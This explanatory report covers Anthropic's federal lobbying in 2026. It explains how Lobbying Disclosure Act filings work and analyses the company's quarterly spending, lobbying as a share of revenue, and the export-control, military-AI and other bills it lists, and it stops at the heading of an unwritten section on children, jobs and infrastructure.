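# Anthropic's federal lobbying disclosures in 2026

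## How US law makes companies report their lobbying

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence models. In its federal lobbying reports, Anthropic (2026) describes itself as an AI safety and research company that builds "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable of the day.

Anthropic has to file public reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) because it pays people to lobby Congress and the White House. Congress passed the act in 1995 after finding that the older lobbying statutes did not work, partly because they left it unclear who had to register and what they had to disclose. The LDA requires paid lobbyists to publicly disclose their names, their clients and a rough account of their work, but it does not cap lobbying. In 2007 Congress tightened the act by requiring reports every quarter instead of every six months, and by making lobbyists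 disclose government jobs they had held in the previous twenty years instead of the previous two.

Two officers of Congress, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, receive the filings and publish them online. They also issue a joint manual, *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Clerk of the House, 2025). It does not have the force of law, since neither officer can write binding rules. But the statute is terse, and the manual gives filers the official answer on several practical points.

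### Who counts as a lobbyist

The definitions build on one another, starting with the lobbying contact. The U.S. Code defines this as any spoken, written or electronic communication to a "covered official", on behalf of a client, about federal legislation; a regulation, executive order or other government policy; the running of a federal program, including the award of a contract; or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation.

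Covered officials in Congress include every member and the staff of members, committees and leadership. The executive branch list is much more selective, covering the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the most senior department officials, political appointees in policy or confidential jobs, and military officers of one-star rank and above. A company that talks to a brigadier general about winning a contract has made a lobbying contact, but the same conversation with a colonel, or with a career civil servant who manages the program, usually doesn't count.

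The law also exempts nineteen kinds of communication from counting as lobbying contacts. These include testimony to a congressional committee, speeches and published articles, written answers to an official's request for specific information, comments in a public rulemaking, and anything a federal contract compels a company to communicate. So a company can argue for a bill in a hearing and in an essay on its website without making a lobbying contact.

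"Lobbying activities" is the wider term, covering lobbying contacts and the work behind them, such as planning, research and coordination with other lobbyists. This work counts if the person doing it intends it, at the time, for use in a contact. Even a normally exempt communication, such as a phone call to ask where a bill stands, becomes a lobbying activity if the caller is preparing for a later attempt to persuade.

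The law defines a lobbyist as someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of his or her time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. For a full-time employee of a company, 20 percent is about one working day a week. The Clerk of the House gives the example of two lawyers at one firm. One spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and makes some contacts, while the other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying and makes none. Neither meets both the contact and time requirements, so neither is a lobbyist, and the firm does not have to register for that client no matter how much it earns from the work.

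Registration also depends on how much money is involved. A lobbying firm doesn't have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and a company with its own lobbyists doesn't have to register if its lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less in a quarter. These thresholds have applied since January 1, 2025. According to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*, the next inflation adjustment comes on January 1, 2029. The thresholds are irrelevant for a company that spends seven figures a year on lobbying, though they allow small retainers to go unrecorded.

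### The registration, form LD-1

A firm or company that meets these tests has 45 days to register. A lobbying firm files one registration for each client, while a company with its own lobbyists files a single registration that lists itself as the client.

Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic is a typical example. It took effect on December 17, 2025, and the firm signed it thirty days later, on January 16, 2026. The first lines identify the registrant (the lobbying firm) and give its address, a contact person and a description of its business. The next lines do the same for the client, whose business the firm describes as "Artificial Intelligence". Line 10 names four lobbyists, with a space beside each name for any "covered position", meaning a job as a covered official in the previous twenty years. The firm lists jobs in congressional offices for two of the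 four.

Line 11 gives the general issue code, a three-letter label from a fixed list. The firm chose SCI, for science and technology. Line 12 is for the specific issues that the firm has raised or expects to raise, and the firm wrote "Issues relating to safety, development and use of artificial intelligence." The form ends with three disclosures, which cover any other organization that pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and helps direct it, foreign entities with a stake of at least 20 percent or some control, and lobbyists' convictions for offenses such as bribery or fraud.

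A new registration shows that a company has hired a lobbying firm and the general subject of the work, but not the fee, which appears in the first quarterly report.

### The quarterly report, form LD-2

Every registrant then files a report each quarter until it ends its registration, even if it did no lobbying that quarter. The report begins with the names of the registrant and the client, followed by a dollar amount. A lobbying firm enters its income from the client, and a company that lobbies for itself enters its lobbying expenses. The U.S. Code requires only a "good faith estimate" of either amount, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A registrant with less than $5,000 to report checks a box instead of entering an amount.

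The rounding has little effect on large sums. The $1,560,000 that Anthropic reported for the first quarter of 2026 could be off by up to $5,000 either way, or about 0.3 percent. The effect is much larger for small retainers, because a firm that earned $5,700 and a firm that earned $14,000 both report $10,000. The reported sum covers the whole quarter, and the form doesn't break it down by bill, agency or lobbyist.

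The rest of the report consists of one page for each general issue code. Anthropic's first-quarter report has three: CPI (computer industry), SCI and DEF (defense). Each page contains the following.

- **Specific issues.** The filer lists the subjects that its lobbyists worked on, with bill numbers and executive branch actions "to the maximum extent practicable". A bill number on its own is not enough, according to the Clerk of the House, since a long bill may contain only one provision that the client cares about and a member of the public should be able to understand the entry without looking anything up. The form has no field for whether the client was for or against the bill.
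- **Bodies contacted.** The filer picks the House, the Senate and any federal agencies from a menu, and should choose the most specific agency available. It does not give the names of officials, or dates.
- **Lobbyists.** The filer names each of its lobbyists who did any lobbying work in that issue area, whether or not the person made a contact. Employees who help but do not meet the definition of a lobbyist stay anonymous.
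- **Covered positions.** A lobbyist's earlier government jobs have to appear only once for each client, when the filer first lists that person. Anthropic named seven lobbyists in its first-quarter report and gave covered positions for three, all of them marked as new. The blanks beside the other four do not show that they never worked in government. To find out, a reader has to go back to the filing in which each name first appeared.

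Filers use an extra page for updates, such as removing a lobbyist who has left. Further lines repeat the questions about foreign interests and convictions.

### Three ways to count the money

A company that files for itself also has to state which of three accounting methods it used. Anthropic uses Method A, which follows the LDA's definitions. Under Methods B and C, the U.S. Code lets a filer reuse a figure it already calculates for tax purposes. Method B is for charities and other nonprofits that report their lobbying spending to the Internal Revenue Service. Method C is for businesses and trade associations covered by section 162(e) of the tax code, which deals with whether lobbying costs are deductible.

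The tax definitions used in Methods B and C include lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" lobbying, in which an organization urges the public to contact officials. A filer that chooses either method may not subtract these expenses. The tax definitions also cover fewer executive branch officials. If two companies each spend $1 million lobbying Congress and $400,000 lobbying state governments, the one using Method A reports $1 million and the one using Method C reports $1.4 million, even though they spend the same amount on federal lobbying. A company that mainly lobbies agency officials outside the tax definition could instead report less under Method C than under Method A. A filer that elects a tax-based method must use it for the whole calendar year but can change methods the next year, which may make its own totals hard to compare over time.

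Even two Method A totals are not strictly comparable. The LDA has no special record-keeping rules, and the Clerk of the House accepts any reasonable system that the filer follows in good faith. One company might ask its staff to log the share of their time spent on lobbying and apply that share to salaries and overhead. Another might report the entire budget of its Washington office, plus any lobbying costs elsewhere. The second approach tends to give a higher total for the same amount of lobbying.

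The reported spending also covers more people than the lobbyists listed by name. Once a company has registered, it must count the time that all its employees spend on lobbying activities, including employees who fall below the 20 percent line. If a chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a covered official, the company includes the plane ticket and the relevant share of the executive's salary. It should also include the cost of the assistant who wrote the talking points, although neither person is listed in the report.

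### Whether the total includes outside firms' fees

A company that files its own lobbying reports should include its payments to outside lobbying firms in the expenses it reports. The statute leaves some room for doubt, since it refers to the total expenses that "the registrant and its employees incurred in connection with lobbying activities" and does not mention outside firms. But the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate write in their guidance that they have "consistently interpreted" the provision to cover all payments to lobbying firms, even when a firm files its own reports. The company must also include the part of any trade association dues that the association spends on lobbying.

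Adding a company's lobbying report to those of its outside firms counts some spending twice. For example, a hypothetical company might spend $700,000 in a quarter on its own lobbying staff and overhead, and pay $200,000 to one outside firm and $100,000 to another. It would report expenses of $1 million, and the firms would separately report income of $200,000 and $100,000 from it. Adding the three reports gives $1.3 million, which counts the $300,000 paid to the firms twice. The company's own total is the correct figure for its federal lobbying. Subtracting the firms' reported income from that total leaves roughly what the company spent in-house and on dues. The result is approximate because every reported figure is a rounded estimate.

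The rule also allows a rough check. A company's reported expenses should be higher than the combined fees its firms report, so a lower figure would suggest a mistake. Passing this check does not prove that the company followed the rule, because its in-house costs alone might exceed the fees.

### Deadlines, reviewers and audits

Quarterly reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, on April 20, July 20, October 20 and January 20, or the next business day if the date falls on a weekend or holiday. Anthropic filed its first-quarter report for 2026 on the evening of April 20. Registrants and individual lobbyists also report political contributions on form LD-203, due on January 30 and July 30. The Secretary and the Clerk cannot grant extensions.

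Because of the filing schedule, a registered company that hires a new lobbyist on April 1 does not have to name that person until July 20. By then, the lobbyist may have spent more than three months talking to Congress.

The Secretary and the Clerk review the filings for accuracy, completeness and timeliness, and write to filers about defects. If a filer does not respond properly within 60 days, the Secretary and the Clerk refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. A knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt violation can bring up to five years in prison.

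Each year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, tests how well filers comply. For its latest audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO drew a random sample of 101 from the 71,497 quarterly reports covering July 2024 to June 2025. Auditors interviewed the filers and asked for documents supporting each part of the report. The percentages in the table are estimates for all the reports in that population, most with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

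| Part of the report | Share of reports with full documentation |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| Issue codes | 87% |
| Lobbying of the Senate | 84% of reports that listed it |
| Lobbying of the House | 82% of reports that listed it |
| Federal agencies contacted | 81% of reports that listed any (margin up to 14 points) |
| Individual lobbyists | 80% |

The money is thus the best-documented part of a typical report. Filers have no legal duty to keep paperwork, so missing paperwork does not make an entry false. Disclosure was worse for lobbyists' earlier government jobs ("covered positions"), which an estimated 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose properly. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

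GAO's audit is evidence about filers in general, because its sample included no reports filed by Anthropic or by a firm on its behalf and the period it covered ended before 2026. GAO did not look for people who should have registered but never did, or test whether filers had disclosed all of their lobbying.

Enforcement consists mostly of reminders. The US Attorney's Office has one full-time employee and three part-time paralegals for this work, with prosecutors available as needed. It received 12,391 referrals for missing reports from the filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 about 46 percent of those filers had complied. Officials did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal enforcement action against a lobbyist under the act in 2025.

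## What Anthropic reported spending, quarter by quarter

Anthropic began reporting its own lobbying in 2024. Its registration took effect on March 19, when only twelve days remained in the January to March period covered by its first quarterly report. The table gives the total from each quarterly report through June 2026. The first nine totals come from Legilist, a website that republishes official lobbying records. The tenth comes from *Lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a political reform group.

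| Quarter | Reported total | Change from the quarter before | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $100,000 | – | – |
| April–June 2024 | $150,000 | +50% | – |
| July–September 2024 | $220,000 | +47% | – |
| October–December 2024 | $250,000 | +14% | – |
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 | +44% | 3.6 times |
| April–June 2025 (amended) | $920,000 | +156% | 6.1 times |
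| July–September 2025 | $1,010,000 | +10% | 4.6 times |
| October–December 2025 | $840,000 | −17% | 3.4 times |
| January–March 2026 | $1,560,000 | +86% | 4.3 times |
| April–June 2026 | $1,970,000 | +26% | 2.1 times |

The last total is nearly twenty times the first. Spending fell only once, at the end of 2025, and the form has no field for explaining a decrease.

Rounding makes the early percentages rough. The 50 percent rise in the second quarter of 2024 could have been anywhere from 38 to 63 percent, while the 26 percent rise in the second quarter of 2026 was between 25 and 27 percent.

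Anthropic reported spending $720,000 in 2024 and $3.13 million in 2025. For the first half of 2026, it reported $3.53 million ($1.56 million plus $1.97 million). That is 2.8 times the $1.28 million it reported for the first half of 2025, and $400,000 more than it reported for all of 2025.

### Lobbying in 2023

Anthropic was already paying for lobbying before it registered. Its outside firm, Aquia Group, began work in March 2023, according to Legis1, a website that analyzes lobbying filings. PowerMap (2026), another website, puts Anthropic's total for that year at $280,000, citing Senate filings, Bloomberg Government and the tracking group OpenSecrets. PowerMap's 2024 figure equals the sum of Anthropic's four reports, which is some reason to trust its 2023 figure. However, Anthropic filed no report of its own for 2023 that could confirm it.

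The totals for the two years also cover different kinds of spending. Anthropic filed no report of its own for 2023, so that year's $280,000 presumably consists of the income that outside firms reported. The $720,000 for 2024 should cover outside firms' fees as well as Anthropic's own staff and overhead. If Anthropic employees talked to officials in 2023 without reaching the threshold for registration, nobody had to report what that cost. PowerMap's growth rate of 157 percent from 2023 to 2024 therefore probably overstates the change.

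### Where the growth came from

Anthropic's reported quarterly spending rose by $560,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and by $720,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Together, these two increases account for about two-thirds of the growth since early 2024. The second is as large as Anthropic's total reported spending for 2024.

The reports do not show whether an increase went to salaries, outside firms, trade association dues or office costs, but other details in the filings narrow the possibilities a little. Anthropic hired the firm Continental Strategy in May 2025, and Legis1 puts the firm's income from Anthropic at $180,000 through September. Even if all of that fell in the second quarter, it would explain less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest must have gone to Anthropic's own operation, dues or other firms.

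Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 named seven lobbyists, three of them new, compared with the four that Legis1 counted for July to September 2025. The company had also just hired the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) connects the company's activity in those months with its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. The timing fits, and Anthropic listed the dispute's main subjects in its report. But the Kountoupes registration took effect in mid-December 2025, so Anthropic had started expanding its lobbying before the quarter began. There is also no way to tell how much of the $1.56 million went to lobbying on the Pentagon dispute and how much to other issues, such as energy permits.

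The $410,000 increase in the following quarter is harder to trace to new lobbyists, because Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists the same seven as before. One possible cause is that the new hires were now on the payroll for a full quarter. Justin Maturo, for instance, worked in a congressional office until January 2026, so Anthropic may have paid him for only part of the first quarter. The company could also have paid its outside firms more, or counted more time from executives and other employees who are not registered lobbyists.

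### The amended report

Anthropic first reported spending $910,000 for April to June 2025, then amended the figure to $920,000. The $10,000 difference is the smallest the form can show and has almost no effect on the growth rates.

The duplicate can still cause a large error because the records list both versions. Someone who adds every entry for 2025 will get $4.04 million instead of $3.13 million and conclude that Anthropic spent less in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it spent more.

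Legis1 gives Anthropic's cumulative spending through the third quarter of 2025 as $4.94 million, but the valid totals for that period add up to $3.01 million. The $1.93 million difference is exactly the superseded $910,000 plus the $1.02 million that Legis1 lists for three outside firms. Anthropic's own totals should already include those firms' fees, so Legis1 appears to have counted both sums twice.

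### Dating the $2 million quarter

Anthropic signed its lobbying report for April to June 2026 at 8:52 p.m. on July 20, the day it was due. Issue One called the quarter's $1.97 million total a record for the company. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, also reported that total and a 26 percent rise. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) rounded the total to "nearly $2 million".

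A writer who used the phrase "the last three months" about Anthropic's federal lobbying in September 2026 must have meant April to June. The official records cover calendar quarters, so they contain no total for the three months before an article's date. The July to September quarter had not ended, and reports for it were not due until October 20. The only other 2026 quarter on file was the first, and its total of $1.56 million was well short of $2 million. By mid-September, the most recent spending in the April to June figure was about 11 weeks old.

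On September 19, the New York Post reported that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The donation is about twenty times what Anthropic reported for lobbying in the $2 million quarter, but companies do not include political donations in their quarterly lobbying totals. Anthropic also made the second of its two payments, for $20 million, in late July, after that quarter had closed.

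### July to September 2026

The table stops at June because the figure for the next quarter combines Anthropic's spending with that of its rival OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published the figure in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) on October 21, the day after the lobbying reports were due. It found that the three companies spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

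Anthropic's share of the $7.5 million cannot be worked out from these numbers. A 23 percent rise for the group could include a steep rise at one company and a fall at another. Subtracting what OpenAI and Nvidia reported would not give a reliable figure for Anthropic, because POGO seems to count more than the companies' own totals. If $7.5 million is 23 percent above the second quarter, POGO's second-quarter figure was about $6.1 million. The totals that Issue One gives for the three companies in that quarter ($1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI) add up to only $4.42 million. The combined figure therefore does not show whether Anthropic exceeded its record of $1.97 million in the third quarter.

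### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Anthropic published its revenue in October 2026, in the prospectus it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its initial public offering. It added third-quarter results on November 2. *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026), by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives revenue of $33.24 billion for January to September 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $16.28 billion for the first half. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, cites Bloomberg for the rounded first-half figure of $16.3 billion.

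The division for the first half of 2026 is therefore:

$3,530,000 ÷ $16,280,000,000 = 0.000217, or about 0.022 percent.

In other words, Anthropic spent about $217 on federal lobbying for every $1 million it took in.

Anadolu Ajansı also gives revenue of $2.55 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $1.38 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $1.17 billion for the first half of that year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting that from the figure for the first half of 2026 leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

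| Period | Lobbying | Revenue | Lobbying as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.28 million | $1.17 billion | 0.109% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.01 million | $1.38 billion | 0.073% |
| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million | $4.7 billion | 0.033% |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $11.6 billion | 0.017% |
| January–June 2026 | $3.53 million | $16.28 billion | 0.022% |

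Anthropic's reported lobbying spending nearly tripled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Revenue grew almost fourteenfold over the same period, so lobbying's share of revenue fell by about four-fifths. If lobbying had grown as fast as revenue, Anthropic would have reported nearly $18 million for the first half of 2026.

The dollar totals are a better guide than the falling share to how Anthropic's lobbying effort changed. The cost of lobbying depends mostly on how many people a company employs and hires for it, and lobbyists' salaries don't rise with software sales. Anthropic was growing so fast that the share would have dropped even if it had doubled its Washington staff every year, so the drop is not a sign that it was losing interest in Washington.

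Lobbying is a very small expense for Anthropic. At the second quarter's rate of sales, the company took in $1.97 million, the amount it spent on lobbying, about every 22 minutes. Most of that revenue went to costs, but the lobbying total was also only about 0.2 percent of the $974 million operating profit that Nolan reports for the quarter. Anthropic could have spent several times as much on lobbying without a visible effect on its results, so cost alone is unlikely to have kept the total to about $2 million.

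## The bills and policy subjects named in the reports

Anthropic's reported spending rose by 26 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. It listed three bills by number in the first quarter and twelve in the second. Its full list, which also includes general subjects, a regulation and the federal budget, grew from 16 entries to 25.

| Bill | Subject | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|---|
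| H.R.6875, AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip exports and distillation | Yes | Yes |
| H.R.8170, MATCH Act | Export controls | No | Yes |
| S.1705, Chip Security Act | Chip exports | No | Yes |
| S.4707, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Military AI | No | Yes |
| S.4656, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Military AI | No | Yes |
| S.4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027 | Intelligence agencies | No | Yes |
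| H.R.7757, KIDS Act | Children's online safety | Yes | Yes |
| S.3062, GUARD Act | Children and chatbots | No | Yes |
| S.4046, Economy of the Future Commission Act | Jobs and the economy | Yes | Yes |
| S.3108, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Jobs and the economy | No | Yes |
| S.4476, Workforce Transparency Act | Jobs and the economy | No | Yes |
| S.4728, Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act | Infrastructure security | No | Yes |
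| AI National Security Safeguards Act (no number) | National security | No | Yes |

In both quarters, Anthropic also listed the annual defense authorization bill, the 2027 federal budget and a chip export rule (docket BIS-2025-0001).

Part of the growth reflects new bills in Congress. Two of the military bills date from June 2026, so Anthropic could not have listed them by number in the first quarter. The Senate numbers its bills in order, so S.4728 is also from June or later. But the Chip Security Act, the GUARD Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act all date from 2025. Anthropic either began lobbying on those three in the spring or had earlier covered them with a general entry.

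The American Action Forum, a policy institute, has counted at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, according to POGO. Even if that count includes all twelve numbered bills in Anthropic's reports, they make up only about an eighth of it.

The number of issue codes rose from three to seven, but the range of subjects grew less than that increase suggests. The four new codes are for health, consumer issues, energy and labor. Anthropic had already listed health care, energy infrastructure and the workforce in the first quarter, under the codes for computers and science. In the second-quarter *Lobbying Report*, every entry on the four new pages also appears on the computer industry page, so a count of pages or codes includes the same subjects more than once.

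### What came in and what went out

Besides the new bills, Anthropic added "Cybersecurity" to a general entry on reliability, infrastructure and national security. It also added an entry for "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", which could refer to government supervision of AI companies or to human supervision of AI systems. In the first quarter, distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, shared an entry with export controls. In the second quarter, Anthropic kept that entry and added a separate one for distillation.

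Two subjects, "User Wellbeing" and "Supply Chain, Interconnection, Permitting", disappeared from the list. In the AI industry, "user wellbeing" usually means the effect of chatbots on the people who talk to them. "Interconnection" here means joining a data center or power plant to the electricity grid. Anthropic may still have lobbied on both subjects. The GUARD Act, which was added to the list in the same quarter, deals with chatbots and young users, and permits for power lines would fit under "Energy Infrastructure", which stayed on the list.

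Anthropic's federal budget entry for the first quarter listed money for the Census Bureau, the Food and Drug Administration, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to scientific research. The second-quarter entry listed only the Genesis Mission. Anthropic has a direct interest in that program because it signed a cooperation agreement with the department in December 2025. Its interest in the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics is less obvious. Both collect data that could show how AI affects businesses and jobs, which Anthropic also studies, but the first-quarter entry does not give a purpose or say whether the company wanted more money for them.

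In the first-quarter report, the defense entry covered national security and the Pentagon's "acceptable use policy" in the authorization and appropriations bills. The second-quarter entry dropped appropriations and acceptable use, and added export controls and the renewal of the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law lets the president direct private companies' production for national defense. Pentagon officials had threatened in February to use it against Anthropic. The acceptable use policy still appeared in a separate entry on procurement.

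The lists changed more between 2025 and 2026. According to Legis1, Anthropic's report for July to September 2025 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. It also included the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a shared national computing resource for researchers, and four executive orders on AI education, data center permits, the government's own use of AI and AI exports. None of these is on either 2026 list, though the chip export rule is on all three lists.

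Reports can also list expired bills. Legis1 found the 2023 version of the CREATE AI Act in the 2025 report. That version had expired with the previous Congress, and Legis1 notes that a new one was before Congress by then. An entry that recurs from quarter to quarter may therefore reflect copying as well as continued lobbying.

### Chip exports and distillation

Anthropic's clearest public position is that the government should restrict exports of advanced chips. Training and running large AI models takes tens of thousands of these chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Supporters of export controls argue that limiting China's supply slows its military and its AI companies. Opponents, including chipmakers, argue that the controls reduce American companies' sales and push China to develop its own chips.

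The rule that Anthropic lists as BIS-2025-0001 is the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other adversaries remained barred from buying them. In a public statement in April 2025, Anthropic supported the rule and asked the government to tighten parts of it, for example by lowering the number of chips a buyer in the middle group could import without a license.

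The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Anthropic was still listing the rule more than a year later. The company may have been lobbying on what should replace it, or may have carried the entry over from earlier reports.

Around the same time, the administration agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Ben Buchanan, an adviser to Anthropic and one of the diffusion rule's main architects, had opposed the deal. His view was not necessarily the company's. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, took a more qualified position in public. He favored building data centers abroad with American chips, but compared them to factories that could one day make both cars and tanks, and wanted careful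 attention to security in countries that had not been close allies.

At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Weeks earlier, President Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China.

**AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R.6875).** This was the only export bill that Anthropic listed by number in both quarters. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 in response to the same decision on Nvidia. It would give Congress time to review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. Mast's committee approved it in January 2026. The bill's aim closely fits Amodei's statements, which suggests that Anthropic supported it in general. Anthropic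 also connected the bill with distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities that involves no shipment of chips. The company may have wanted the bill to cover that too, but the entry gives no detail.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its answers and training their own models on them. It argued that this strengthens the case for chip controls, because distillation at that scale also takes advanced chips. A rule against distillation would serve the national security purpose Anthropic gives for it, and would also protect the company's commercial interest in Claude.

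**Chip Security Act (S.1705).** Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced this bill in May 2025. Export controls apply when a chip leaves the United States, but smugglers can buy chips through a company in a permitted country and send them on to China. As introduced, the bill would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. It is more about enforcing existing limits than deciding what they should be. In its April 2025 statement, Anthropic asked for more money for export enforcement, which is consistent with support for the bill but is not an endorsement.

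Anthropic described its interest in the **MATCH Act (H.R.8170)** only as "matters related to export controls". This does not meet the Clerk of the House's standard for a clear entry because it omits both the goods the bill covers and the provision Anthropic cared about.

The phrase "export controls" also became more ambiguous during the second quarter. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, Axios reported. Until then, a reader could assume that the company was mostly arguing for limits on chips that other companies sell. After June, the phrase could also cover arguments against limits on its own models, and the form does not separate the two within an entry.

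### Military AI

The two military bills are the most closely connected with Anthropic's own conduct. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Both bills would regulate these uses, but in different ways.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, came first with the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S.4656, dated June 2. It would require the defense secretary to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence". The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) from Gillibrand's office lists four categories: nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations. AI systems for these uses would have to pass realistic operational tests and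 receive written approval from either the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a Pentagon under secretary.

The bill would also bar most autonomous lethal systems, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Companies that build frontier models for the Pentagon would have to report the theft of a model, or deliberate tampering with its training data, within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or dangerous behavior by a model.

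Six days later, Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both Democrats, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), or S.4707. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons's office describes a policy of the fullest practicable military use of AI and autonomous systems, subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to monitor a system, notice unintended behavior and shut it down by hand. The bill would sort weapons and other AI systems into two risk levels, with human oversight to match, and would prohibit using military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States. In its announcement, Senator Coons's office also listed rigorous testing before deployment and impact assessments to protect civil liberties.

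The Coons and Reed bill comes close to Anthropic's limit on surveillance but matches its limit on weapons less closely. The bill's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment could allow weapons that choose targets themselves, if commanders have set the conditions for their use. Gillibrand's bill would restrict such weapons more tightly. Amodei said in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently, so his position is compatible with either bill.

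Anthropic could also have supported one part of a bill and opposed another. For example, it might have welcomed Gillibrand's limits on surveillance but asked for more than 72 hours to report a theft, since a company may not know what the intruders took in the first days after a break-in. Its entries for the two bills mention only "Artificial Intelligence", which every section of both bills concerns, so they don't show which sections it lobbied on.

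Neither bill had left committee in the latest available trackers. BillTrack50's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* showed S.4707 there in late July, and PolicySoup's *S. 4656 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the same for Gillibrand's bill at the start of September. A stalled bill can still become law as part of a larger one, in this case the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Congress has passed an authorization act every year for more than sixty years, so legislators often attach proposals to it that might not pass alone.

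Coons and Reed had an advantage because Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The committee approved its defense bill on June 10, two days after they introduced theirs, and Liang (2026) found in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the defense bill largely tracks their language. Gillibrand had no cosponsors at first and planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to the defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

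Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's text as essentially banning the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force, without appropriate human judgment. The text would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The headline attributes these limits to Anthropic's concerns, which is plausible because the company's quarrel with the Pentagon had made both uses a public issue. That doesn't mean Anthropic's lobbyists obtained the limits. Liang also describes the committee as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, which doesn't fit well with the headline's "ban on AI killer robots".

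The defense authorization entry may therefore matter more than the two bills that Anthropic listed by number. It is also harder to interpret, because the bill has hundreds of provisions and Anthropic's entry covers AI, national security, export controls and the Defense Production Act without citing a section. Anthropic also left out the bill's numbers (H.R.8800 in the House and S.4784 in the Senate), so searching lobbying records for them would miss its entry.

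Anthropic listed two other national security bills. The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027, S.4615, is the corresponding annual bill for the intelligence agencies. The AI National Security Safeguards Act appears without a number, which may mean that Anthropic lobbied on a draft before anyone introduced it. The law covers legislative proposals as well as bills before Congress.

### Children, jobs and infrastructure

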